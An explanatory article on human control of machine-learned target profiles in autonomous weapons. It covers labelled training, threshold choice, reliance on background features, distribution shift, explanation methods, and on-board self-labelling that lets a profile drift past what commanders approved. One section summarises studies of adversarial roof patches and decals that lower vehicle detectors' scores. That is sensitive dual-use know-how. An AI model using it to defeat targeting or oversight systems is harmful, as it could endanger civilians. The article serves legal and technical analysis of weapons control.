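# Human control of machine-learned target profiles that change after approval

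## What a target profile is and what a person approves

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets from sensor data without a person choosing each one. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians, while an operator watches and can intervene.

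An autonomous weapon's target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. Engineers can write a simple profile by hand or use machine learning to derive one from examples. People may be unable to state the conditions of a learned profile fully. The profile may also change after people have approved it, so that whoever launches the weapon relies on a judgement about a different profile. How far people can control such changes is a question for engineers, military lawyers, commanders and the states that have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

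### From sensor to force

*Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36, gives the fullest account of the term. In the process it describes, sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at that time and place if the analysis meets certain conditions. No person looks at the data before the weapon applies force. People decide only the period and area in which this process may run.

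Moyes contrasts this with weapons that apply force to "a where and when". A gun crew fires a shell at a particular spot at a particular moment because a commander judges that the intended target is there. The crew can attack anything they can locate in space and time, because the weapon does not use a description of a tank to distinguish it from other things. The shell hits whatever is at the spot. The attack may still miss the intended target if the intelligence is faulty or the shell lands wide.

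When a weapon applies force to "a what" rather than to a set location, its commander does not know exactly where the target is or when it will appear, and may not know whether it is in the area at all. The weapon therefore needs a target profile, which determines which sensor readings count as a target and so lead to force. Moyes credits the distinction between a location and "a what" to remarks by the researcher Heather Roff at a Geneva meeting in 2016. Some guided missiles fall in between. The missile follows a radar signal, so the place of impact is not fixed in advance, but an operator has looked at that particular signal and chosen it.

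Existing profiles are based on what a weapon's sensors can measure. Many landmines respond to weight, some anti-armour munitions to the heat and shape of a vehicle, some torpedoes to sound, and missile-defence systems to radar signatures. The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area before it attacks. According to Sari, it searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks on a match without human confirmation. People chose hostile radars as the category and decided which signatures belong in the library, and the weapon finds the individual radars. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, likewise write that the weapon carries out general decisions that people made in advance, some of them as early as the design stage.

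### The profile and the intended target

The simplest profile is a single number. In a common kind of anti-personnel mine, weight on a plate compresses a spring, and the mine explodes when the weight exceeds about 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine can work the same way, with a threshold of about 150 kg. Moyes offers these figures only as indications, since models differ. In *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), Moyes gives 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and perhaps 30 to 50 kg or more for anti-vehicle mines.

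A little notation will be useful later. Let x be a sensor reading, s(x) a score that the weapon computes from it, and τ (tau) a threshold. The target profile is then

P = {x : s(x) ≥ τ},

that is, every reading whose score reaches the threshold. For the anti-personnel mine, x is the push on the plate, s(x) is simply its size in kilograms, and τ is 10. A learned profile has the same form, but there the score comes out of training on examples and may depend on thousands of measurements at once.

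A target profile can cover more than the intended target, which is what the people using the weapon mean to strike. The mine's users mean to strike enemy soldiers, but its profile covers anything that presses on the plate with more than 10 kg, so farmers, most children, cattle and carts also set it off. These are false matches, meaning things that fit the profile but are not intended targets.

Raising the threshold to 150 kg makes the profile smaller. Most people walking over the mine now fall outside it, but buses, tractors and some people still fall within it. In 2001 the British organisation Landmine Action had sports scientists at Loughborough University test which everyday movements could detonate an anti-vehicle mine. They found that a skipping child can easily press down with more than 150 kg. Anyone who thought of the threshold in terms of body weight would have missed this, even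 though the profile was a single number that anybody could read.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari reports that many in the Geneva discussions place mines outside the definition, partly because a separate treaty protocol already covers them, and argues that a mine only reacts to a stimulus and doesn't choose between candidates. The example holds either way, because any weapon that works from a profile has an intended set and an actual set, and the two never match exactly.

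If developers narrow the profile enough to eliminate false matches, it will also miss real targets, such as a tank whose reading falls just outside the profile because it stands at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree. Moyes points out in the podcast that a buyer who has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a munition does not want it to drop to the ground because a tank looked slightly different from the model. Military users therefore have a reason to want a somewhat broader profile, which also matches things that are not targets.

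The risk from false matches depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose a commander sends a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine against enemy armour, and it strikes once and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in the area. If one armoured vehicle and nine civilian ones are present, it has a one in ten chance of hitting the armoured vehicle. In a stretch of desert that holds only enemy vehicles, the same profile produces no false matches. Existing weapons have stayed tolerable largely because people kept them in settings more like the desert. Even in those settings, this control has sometimes failed. Minor and colleagues note that missile-defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft that matched their profiles.

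### Who approves what

People speak loosely of a human having "approved" a weapon. At least three people do so, and they approve different things.

When the developer approves a version for release, it is in effect stating that this profile, with these parameters, performs as the test results indicate. Moyes asks that the tests measure more than performance against the intended target. They must also identify what else sets the weapon off, and someone must tell commanders. If engineers build a profile around engine heat, test it only on armoured vehicles, and tell commanders that it targets armoured vehicles, the commanders won't learn from this that a bus could also set it off.

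The legal reviewer approves a weapon for a range of uses. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the normal or expected circumstances of use, not a particular attack. In the ICRC's view, a reviewer can do this only if the weapon is understandable and predictable enough for the reviewer to know in advance how it will behave. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has its own procedures. Under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it is exempt, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of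 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, to keep pace with AI.

The commander approves an attack with a specific weapon and area for a set time. The commander is also responsible for the attack under the law of armed conflict, where three rules matter most.

- Distinction requires those who attack to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
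- Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

A commander using a gun applies these rules to a known object, but one activating an autonomous weapon does not yet know what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, whoever or whatever might trigger it, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Sari partly disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the actual thing struck, so nobody can fully discharge it at activation. On either view, the commander has to know what falls inside the profile. Moyes expects a commander to know what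 the sensor values mean in practice, such as that civilian lorries will also trigger the weapon, but not the values themselves.

Each of these people relies on the work of the one before. The commander has not tested the weapon, and the reviewer has probably seen the developer's results but not every trial behind them. Such reliance is normal in any large organisation, and it works as long as they are all referring to the same profile.

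Whether they are depends on how the profile can change. A frozen profile is a learned profile whose parameters do not change after the responsible person approves it. An update is a new version that people prepare outside the weapon and load between missions. In on-board learning, the weapon changes its own profile using data it encounters in use. After an update, the developer, the reviewer and the commander can all check the profile again before the next launch, though they may not do so. If on-board learning changes the profile during a mission, the change comes after all three have given their approval.

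### Opacity and change

In November 2019 Article 36 put the matter as a proposal for a treaty. Its policy note, also by Moyes, would bring all weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor data under regulation and would ban some of them outright. One ban covers weapons that use sensors to target people, which the ICRC (2026) has also sought in a working paper for the Geneva talks. The other covers weapons so complex that nobody can meaningfully control them, and here the note names two kinds:

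- weapons whose profiles come from machine learning in such a way that commanders do not know the actual characteristics that will trigger force, and so cannot tell when false matches are likely;
- weapons whose profiles change within the system after it has gone into use, without a human commander's approval of the change.

The reason for both is that a commander who faces either kind cannot evaluate the particular risks it poses to civilians. But the faults are different, and a remedy for one may do nothing to fix the other.

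Even a profile that never changes can be opaque, so freezing a profile does not fix this fault. Moyes's example in the podcast is a learned detector that is extremely reliable at identifying tanks. Tests can establish that reliability, but they are far less informative about what else the detector would label a tank, because the pattern it responds to need not resemble anything a person would notice.

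A target profile can be perfectly clear and still be faulty because it changes. Suppose an anti-vehicle mine could lower its own threshold from 150 kg to 10 kg. Both thresholds would be easy to understand, but the person who laid the mine judged the risk to passers-by at 150 kg, and that judgement would not apply at 10 kg.

Opacity and change after activation often occur together and are easy to conflate. The summary of the ICRC's position paper treats change after activation as an example of a weapon functioning opaquely. In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asks states to prohibit "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, a word that covers both. Grouping them may be sensible in a treaty, but it is too coarse for deciding which changes people can control, since a weapon might have one problem without the other.

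In the August 2019 paper, Moyes accepts that a weapon's profiles may change between uses, provided that they are approved for use in that weapon and the commander understands them. The position on changes during use is less settled. One rule suggested in August would prohibit any profile that can change in operation, without exception. The November note objects only to changes that a commander has not approved, and one of its questions for governments is looser still, referring to changes that no human has "specifically certified". Certification by a commander, a reviewer at headquarters or an engineer at the manufacturer would satisfy that wording, although each of them knows different things.

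The concession for changes between uses is also narrow, because it requires understanding as well as approval. If nobody can say what a learned profile responds to, a new version fails the test no matter how many officials have signed for it. By the same reasoning, the version it replaced failed too.

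## How machine learning builds a target profile and what can be known about it

Most of the limits on what people can know about a learned profile come from the way engineers produce it.

### From labelled examples to a score

Engineers first need examples with known contents. People can label a photograph by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming it, but radar images are harder to label. Synthetic aperture radar forms a picture of the ground from echoes. Each pixel holds the energy and timing of an echo, and the picture can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted. Only an experienced viewer can tell similar vehicles apart in it, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). Much of the research therefore uses MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that two American military research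 bodies released in the late 1990s.

The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides recognition into two stages. Detection finds the places in a large scene where a target might be, and classification then assigns each one a type. The learned part of each stage is now usually a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are together written as θ (theta). For an image x, a classifying network computes a value between 0 and 1 for each class on its list, such as the T-72 tank or the ZIL-131 lorry, and the values add up to 1.

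At first these values are little better than guesses. Engineers measure how bad they are with a loss function, most often

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its correct label, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the value that the network gives to that label. If every correct label gets the value 1, the loss is 0, and it grows as those values fall. Software works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with batch after batch of images.

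In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, for example, Shaya (2026) took a network that others had trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on MSTAR, going through the images 30 times. Shaya kept the version that did best on a tenth of the training images, set aside for this purpose, and tested it on 3,203 new images. It identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of them.

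To turn such a network into a target profile, a developer decides which classes count as targets, adds up their values to get the score s(x), and sets a threshold τ. With MSTAR, s(x) could be the total for the eight armoured types, leaving out the lorry and the bulldozer. A civilian bus belongs to none of the ten classes, but the network's ten values for it still add up to 1. With τ at 0.5, the bus counts as armour unless the network assigns at least half of the total to the lorry and the bulldozer. A careful developer would add buses to the training data, but would then have to anticipate every other kind of vehicle that might appear.

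People chose the labels, the examples, the loss function and the threshold. The profile, which is the set of all x with s(x) ≥ τ, follows from those choices, but nobody wrote it down or could list it. ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar collection and the largest public one of its kind that Shaya knows of, holds 97,375 images. Each image has 128 by 128 pixels in 256 shades of grey, so the number of possible images has more than 39,000 digits. Nearly all of these possible images are noise that no radar would record, but those a radar might record are still far too many to check.

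Although anyone with the parameters can compute a given image's score almost instantly, nobody has a general way to use them to describe in words everything that would reach the threshold.

### Setting the threshold

Let D be the detection rate, the share of intended targets whose score reaches τ, and let F be the false-match rate, the share of other things whose score reaches τ. If the developer raises τ, both rates fall, so the system misses more intended targets but makes fewer false matches.

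Suppose an area holds 20 enemy armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian vehicles. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-match rate of 0.5%, the commander should expect 0.95 × 20 = 19 correct matches and 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 civilian ones. About a third of the weapon's matches would be civilian, even with a false-match rate of only 0.5%, because there are a hundred times as many civilian vehicles as enemy ones. The table adds two other cases, also with invented rates.

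| Detection rate | False-match rate | Armoured vehicles matched | Civilian vehicles matched | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 2% | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 2 | 13% |

With the stricter threshold in the last row, the attacker might forgo attacking five armoured vehicles and spare eight civilian ones. Choosing τ therefore means deciding how many civilian vehicles to put at risk for each additional target, even if an engineer sets it and thinks of it as tuning.

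At a false-match rate of 2%, more than two thirds of all matches are civilian. Lowering the threshold could produce that rate, though it would normally raise the detection rate too. The false-match rate could also rise from 0.5% to 2% without any change to the threshold or other parameters, if the developer measured it in one place and the commander uses the weapon in another where civilian vehicles score higher.

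### Incidental features

Training keeps any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to the target. Shaya checked how much of the 99.1% came from the vehicles. Each MSTAR image has a vehicle in the middle, surrounded by ground. Shaya blanked out a large central square, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested the network on these frames alone. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other researchers had reported as early as 2004 that the ground in MSTAR's training and test images is so similar that it reveals which vehicle stood there.

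The ATRNet-STAR dataset, which was supposed to be harder, covers 40 models of civilian car, bus, van and lorry in five scenes. On its standard test, Shaya got 90.8% accuracy from whole images, 87.3% from the vehicle alone and 63.3% from the background alone, against 2.5% for guessing. The vehicle alone was enough for a high score, but nothing in the training forced the network to rely on it.

Shaya then trained the network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Blanking out the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors there. SARATR-X, a larger radar-specific model, relied on the background more than the network that had started from photographs, even though its developers had trained it beforehand on about 180,000 radar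 images.

These error rates come from a test with 40 classes, not from a weapon in use. The test counts mistaking one model of van for another as a failure, though the mistake would make no difference to a commander who wants to hit neither. The training scenes also held fewer images than the test scenes, and one of them had only 11 of the 40 models. But a developer could have truthfully reported the standard score of 99.1%, and the reviewer and the commander would not have learned from it that accuracy depended on the ground.

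### How a frozen profile can strike different things

The model's parameters were the same for the 96.8% and 22.8% results. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

A little more notation shows why freezing a profile doesn't prevent this. The sensor reading x depends on an object o, such as a particular lorry, and also on the conditions c, which include the weather, the background, the viewing angle and the sensor. Write x = g(o, c). The objects that the weapon would strike are then

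S(c) = {o : s(g(o, c)) ≥ τ}.

The profile, as a set of readings, stays the same as long as θ and τ do not change, but S(c) can change whenever c does. For example, a lorry that scores below the threshold on a cool morning may reach it after standing in the sun all afternoon.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, notes that even large general-purpose models do worse on unfamiliar data. It adds that military developers are especially exposed to this problem because large, representative sets of military images are expensive or impossible to collect. Two experiments from TNO, the Dutch institute, indicate the size of the effect.

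Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three drone collections, most of them taken from heights of about 40 to 120 metres. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a detector finds vehicles and how accurately it places boxes around them. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth, where the drones flew at 5 to 20 metres. Adding real infrared images from the two new settings to the training data raised the scores there to 67.5 and 52.3. Substitute infrared images made from ordinary photographs of the same places raised them to at most 62.4 and 41.6. A developer who has no infrared images of the place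 where the weapon will operate can therefore recover only part of the loss by using ordinary photographs.

The other team changed the targets rather than the surroundings. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 24 photographs of each of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Mean average precision was 86.6 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, while camouflage paint and coverings that mostly alter the surface lowered it less. After the team used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. The pictures were ground-level close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. Finding the vehicle at all might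 be harder from the air.

Accuracy also depends on viewing angle. Shaya trained the radar network on images from some angles and tested it on others, always with the same number of training images. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports a more extreme difference between datasets, with one model scoring 0.608 out of 1 on its best dataset and 0.001 on infrared images taken from space of tiny ships.

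These figures, whether accuracy or mean average precision, don't separate errors that drop a tank from the profile, which lose the attacker a target, from errors that add a bus to it, which may kill civilians. Another of Shaya's tests comes closer to measuring the second kind. In that test, 30 of the 40 vehicle models had training images from two angles, 45 degrees apart, and the other 10 had images from only one. When those 10 were tested at the angle they lacked, the network named them correctly 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other 30 models. When no model had training images from that angle, the network had named the same vehicles correctly 22.4% of the time. Shaya attributes the drop to the network treating the appearance of the angle as a clue that the vehicle was one it had met at that angle.

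A developer is likely to have radar images of enemy vehicles from every side, because those are the targets, and far fewer images of the lorries that local farmers drive. If the same effect holds in this case, the system would tend to classify a farmer's lorry seen from an unusual angle as an enemy vehicle. Shaya didn't test military against civilian vehicles. Shaya calls the errors confident, but the experiment counted only which class scored highest, so a high confidence threshold might have rejected some of them.

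Some shifts are easy to detect. A radar always records its own viewing angle, and Shaya suggests that software compare this angle with that of the nearest training image for each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst available, but designers could make it hold fire when the gap is large. Camouflage and unfamiliar ground are harder to detect because no instrument on the weapon reports them.

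### Deliberate deception

An opponent can deliberately cause a distribution shift. Nets and branches hide vehicles from people, and Stein and colleagues' results show that they also work against a detector. Someone with a copy of the learned model can also use a computer to search for a printed pattern that lowers the score as much as possible, although a person would still see a vehicle with an odd pattern on its roof.

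Studies disagree on how well adversarial patterns work on physical objects. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on vehicle roofs and found that the detector's score fell to between about a fifth and a third of its usual value. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from their printed decals, but their physical test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that their simulations had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%. In the simulations, much of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through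 Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that every sample evaded the detector in a small physical test, but the experimenters projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed scenes, without the dust and changing light of a real road.

All three teams tried to hide a vehicle. An opponent might also try to make a harmless object reach the threshold and draw fire, and these experiments provide no evidence on how hard that would be. Freezing the profile does not defend against either tactic, and it may help the opponent, who can study a captured copy for as long as that version stays in service.

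### Explanation methods

Explanation methods estimate which parts of an input produced its score. One common method, Grad-CAM, measures how strongly a network's features in each region of an image raise the score of a chosen class, and displays the result as a heat map over the image. Another uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Researchers divide the image into regions, run the network on every combination of them, and average the difference that each region makes. Three regions (vehicle, shadow and ground) give only eight combinations.

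These methods have found real faults. Shaya describes an earlier study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM to see how their decals worked in simulation. The decals weakened the evidence of a vehicle in the areas they covered and did not shift the network's response elsewhere. A developer who knows about these weaknesses can change the training data before release.

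An older article in Lawfare expressed hope that explanations would give users and weapons reviewers a firmer idea of how a system will perform. The Swedish Defence Research Agency was more cautious. According to a summary of its report by Canada's Inclusive Design Research Centre, the agency judged explanation techniques useful mainly to developers looking for bugs and left open whether they help operators.

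One reason for the caution is that a heat map explains the result for only one image, which someone must already have, so no number of heat maps adds up to a list of what falls inside the profile. A heat map also shows which parts of the image mattered, but not why. If it highlights the turret of a tank, the developer still doesn't know whether a water tank on the roof of a bus would have produced the same result. And nobody looks at an autonomous weapon's sensor data before the strike, so nobody would see an explanation produced at that moment. It could still be useful afterwards. *Command Responsibility* (2021) argues that commanders must be able to investigate why a weapon did something unexpected, and a recorded image with a heat map would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

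### Can a commander know a learned profile?

The legal scholar Joshua Hughes argues that it is nearly impossible to understand how deep-learned target recognition reaches its results, and that such a system can appear to work as intended when it does not. Hughes thinks this makes it harder for commanders, operators and weapons reviewers to fulfil their legal duties, and that fully autonomous weapons should not use such recognition unless developers make it explainable and able to take account of context. Wood and Rebera (2026) write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that commanders normally deal with a weapon's weaknesses by limiting where and when they use it, but can't tell which limits to set if they don't know which mistakes the weapon might make.

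One reply is that commanders don't need to be able to interpret the profile. Moyes, writing for Article 36, asks only that they know what will trigger the weapon, which testing can establish. Being able to read a profile doesn't guarantee that knowledge, as the case of the skipping child and the anti-vehicle mine shows. Shaya
 found that the radar network was relying on the ground by blanking out the vehicles, without interpreting any of the network's parameters.

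Tests can mislead, however, because a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good results can justify using such a system when the same reasoning may one day have disastrous results. MSTAR is a real case of right answers reached for the wrong reasons, though no disaster followed. Testing on images much like the training images will not expose this fault, so testers have to change the conditions on purpose. Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend synthetic images for this, because testers can vary one thing at a time, such as the weather or the background, and see when the detector fails. But synthetic images differ from real ones, so a detector that passes may still fail in the field.

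A more basic difficulty is that test results for a learned profile don't extend far beyond the cases tested. If a mine explodes under 160 kg, it will also explode under 200 kg, so a few trials near the threshold cover everything heavier. A learned score follows no such order. A detector may ignore a white bus and a green bus and still match a green bus with a ladder on its roof at dusk. Testers can estimate how often the civilian vehicles in their sample match under the conditions they tried, but no number of tests on those vehicles gives assurance about a kind of vehicle that was not in the sample.

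The claim that a commander cannot know a learned profile is partly right but too strong. A commander can know, for example, that over this stretch of desert, by day and from this height, about 2 in 100 civilian lorries will match. That is knowledge of what the weapon will strike, which is the kind required in the vehicle example. But a commander cannot have a complete account of what else would match. Testers may be able to cover nearly every kind of object in a desert or on the open sea, where few kinds turn up, but they have little chance of doing so in a town. Hughes too accepts that there are some very narrow circumstances in which such weapons could comply with the rules on targeting.

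Two further replies don't close this gap. The first is that people also make mistakes, and a tired gunner may do worse than a detector. Boothby grants this in the Lieber Institute article but points out that people can usually find out why a person went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with a network. The second, from Wood and Rebera, is that commanders with good character and well-trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they have a minimum of knowledge about how the systems function. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, because even an officer with excellent judgement can't allow for tractors that match the profile if no one has discovered that they do.

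Even a well-tested profile answers only part of the commander's question. Wood (2026) observes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system may reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking into account whether civilians are standing next to them. D and F describe only what matches the profile, not who is nearby.

Test results hold for one set of parameters under the conditions tested. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished a full review of the previous version. They add that if the weapon can rewrite its own program during a mission, people may be unable to establish, even afterwards, which version was running.

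## How a weapon can change its own profile during use

A detector loses accuracy in unfamiliar weather or terrain, or against unfamiliar camouflage, and the weapon may be out of reach of anyone who could update it. Engineers could instead let the weapon adjust its own model with data it collects on the way, which is called on-board learning. This may restore some of the lost accuracy, but it also produces an untested profile.

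### Learning from its own labels

A weapon in flight collects images, but nobody is there to label them. The usual solution is self-labelling, in which the model labels each new image and the software then trains the model on that label as if a person had supplied it. This is a form of test-time adaptation, the wider practice of adjusting a model on unlabelled data during use. A simple version repeats four steps.

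1. The software runs the current model, with parameters θ(t), on a new input x.
2. It takes the class with the highest value as the label, ŷ.
3. It computes the loss L as in ordinary training, treating ŷ as correct.
4. It moves the adjustable parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(x, ŷ; θ(t)).

Here ∇L is how the loss changes with each parameter, and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training before release uses the same formula with human labels. Suppose the model gives a lorry a value of 0.6 for "armour" and 0.4 for "lorry". The step raises the first value and lowers the second, so the next similar lorry might get 0.65 for armour. The model becomes more confident in its guesses this way, whether they are right or wrong.

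A common variant uses no explicit label and instead lowers the entropy of the model's output, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each class's share of the total. Entropy is highest when all classes have equal shares and zero when one class has the entire total, so lowering it tends to favour whichever class is already ahead. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) warns that relying heavily on labels the model generates itself can gradually build up errors in its parameters.

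### A threshold that drifts

Suppose a weapon reduces each vehicle to one reading, such as engine heat. It holds an average of 10 for armour and 4 for civilian vehicles, and it matches any reading above the midpoint, 7. The designers have fixed the civilian average but let the weapon update the armour average, a, each time something matches:

a(t+1) = 0.9 a(t) + 0.1 x.

This is the learning formula above with η = 0.1, if the loss is half the squared distance between x and the average.

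On the way to the area where it may fire, the weapon passes ten trucks, each with a reading of 7.5. All ten are false matches from the start. Each one lowers the armour average, which lowers the threshold by half as much.

| Vehicles passed | Armour average | Threshold | Does a vehicle reading 6.5 match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 7.00 | No |
| 1 truck | 9.75 | 6.88 | No |
| 5 trucks | 8.98 | 6.49 | Yes |
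| 10 trucks | 8.37 | 6.19 | Yes |
| 10 trucks, then 10 tanks reading 10 | 9.43 | 6.72 | No |

By the fifth truck, the weapon treats a vehicle reading 6.5 as a target, which it would not have done at launch, even though nothing has malfunctioned. If the trucks keep coming, the threshold approaches 5.75, and vehicles that read between 5.75 and 7 start to count as armour and lower the average further. The rule does not stop the threshold from falling to the civilian average of 4.

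The last row shows why investigators would need a record of every intermediate version of the profile. If the weapon struck the vehicle after the tenth truck and then passed ten tanks, anyone who recovered its software would find a threshold of 6.72 and might wrongly conclude that the weapon could not have matched a reading of 6.5.

A weight of 0.1 is large, and real systems usually learn more slowly. With a weight of 0.001, it would take 511 trucks to bring the threshold below 6.5. But if a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software treats each picture as a new example, one truck that stays in view for 52 seconds has the same effect as 511 trucks.

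Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, worked out when this kind of drift feeds itself. Their model also has two classes, keeps a running average for each, and labels its own data. Let D be the true distance between the two class averages, d the distance still separating the drifting average from the other class, and ε (epsilon) the share of its self-made labels for the drifting class that are wrong. On average, the drift continues as long as

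ε > 1 − d/D.

With averages of 10 and 4, D is 6. At launch d is also 6, so any errors start the drift. Once the armour average has fallen to 8.37, d is 4.37, and more than 27% of the "armour" labels must be wrong for the drift to continue. A weapon that makes few mistakes should therefore drift only a limited distance. But a lower threshold lets in more civilian vehicles, which raises ε. If the condition holds for long enough, one class absorbs everything. The 27% figure is only a rough guide for the trucks, because Hoang and colleagues added errors by flipping labels, whereas the trucks are unusually hot civilian vehicles.

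### What the weapon is learning

On-board learning can serve quite different purposes, and some are easier to control than others.

A weapon might adapt to the conditions in which its sensor works, such as fog, a dirty lens or a hot afternoon. This adaptation is meant to change which readings match so that the weapon would still strike the same objects, whereas a frozen profile keeps the matching readings fixed even when conditions change which objects produce them. Testers can check that a tank still matches in fog and a bus still does not. Designers can also restrict which parameters can change. Some corrections don't need labels the weapon generates itself. For example, many infrared cameras briefly close an internal shutter and use it as a uniform reference to even out their readings.

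A weapon might instead refine a class that it already has, for example by learning what tanks look like with new camouflage. The class keeps its name, but the set of objects it covers is meant to change. People then have to decide how much that set may change before "armour" no longer describes what the commander agreed to strike. The ten trucks are an example of this kind of change, since the weapon treated them as a slightly different kind of armour.

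Better learning cannot settle whether a new class of object should be added as a target. Software can group objects that look alike, but their similarity does not establish that anyone intends to strike them or may lawfully do so. A group of unfamiliar aircraft, for example, might be bombers or airliners.

Even the grouping is unreliable. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, trained a model on 50 labelled classes of everyday photographs, then gave it five batches of unlabelled photographs, each mixing ten new classes with old ones. Accuracy fell from 90.6% at the start to 61.3% at the end, when the model scored 62.7% on the 90 classes from earlier stages and 48.5% on the ten newest. Part of the fall comes from having to choose among 100 classes instead of 50. Still, this was the best result of the eight methods compared.

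Forgetting is another part of the fall. Training on new examples changes parameters that the old classes also depend on, and if the old examples are no longer available, nothing in the loss penalises new mistakes on them. This happens even when people provide the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, studied forgetting with radar images of 24 types of target, including the T-72 tank. They added seven aircraft one at a time, including the B-52 bomber and the Cessna 208, a light civil aircraft. A person had to label the small number of images used to add each one. To limit forgetting, they froze the main network and trained only small added parts.

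Forgetting could make a weapon's model stop recognising tanks, so the attacker would miss targets. It could also make the model stop recognising ambulances, which it may then assign to some other class, possibly one that counts as a target.

### Gains on short runs and collapse on long ones

Most experiments on test-time adaptation use ImageNet-C, a collection of ordinary photographs corrupted with noise, blur, fog and other effects. *Tent* (2020), which later methods followed, lowers the entropy of a network's predictions by adjusting a small set of parameters that scale and shift the signals inside the network. Its error rate on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only renormalised those signals for the new data.

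That result came from adapting to one corruption at a time. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gave way to another. On the easiest streams, a model with no adaptation got 34.1% of images right and Tent got 3.9%. Almost every method tested eventually collapsed, which the paper defines as falling below the accuracy of the unadapted model. The paper's own remedy, resetting the model to its original parameters every 1,000 steps, raised accuracy to 49.3%.

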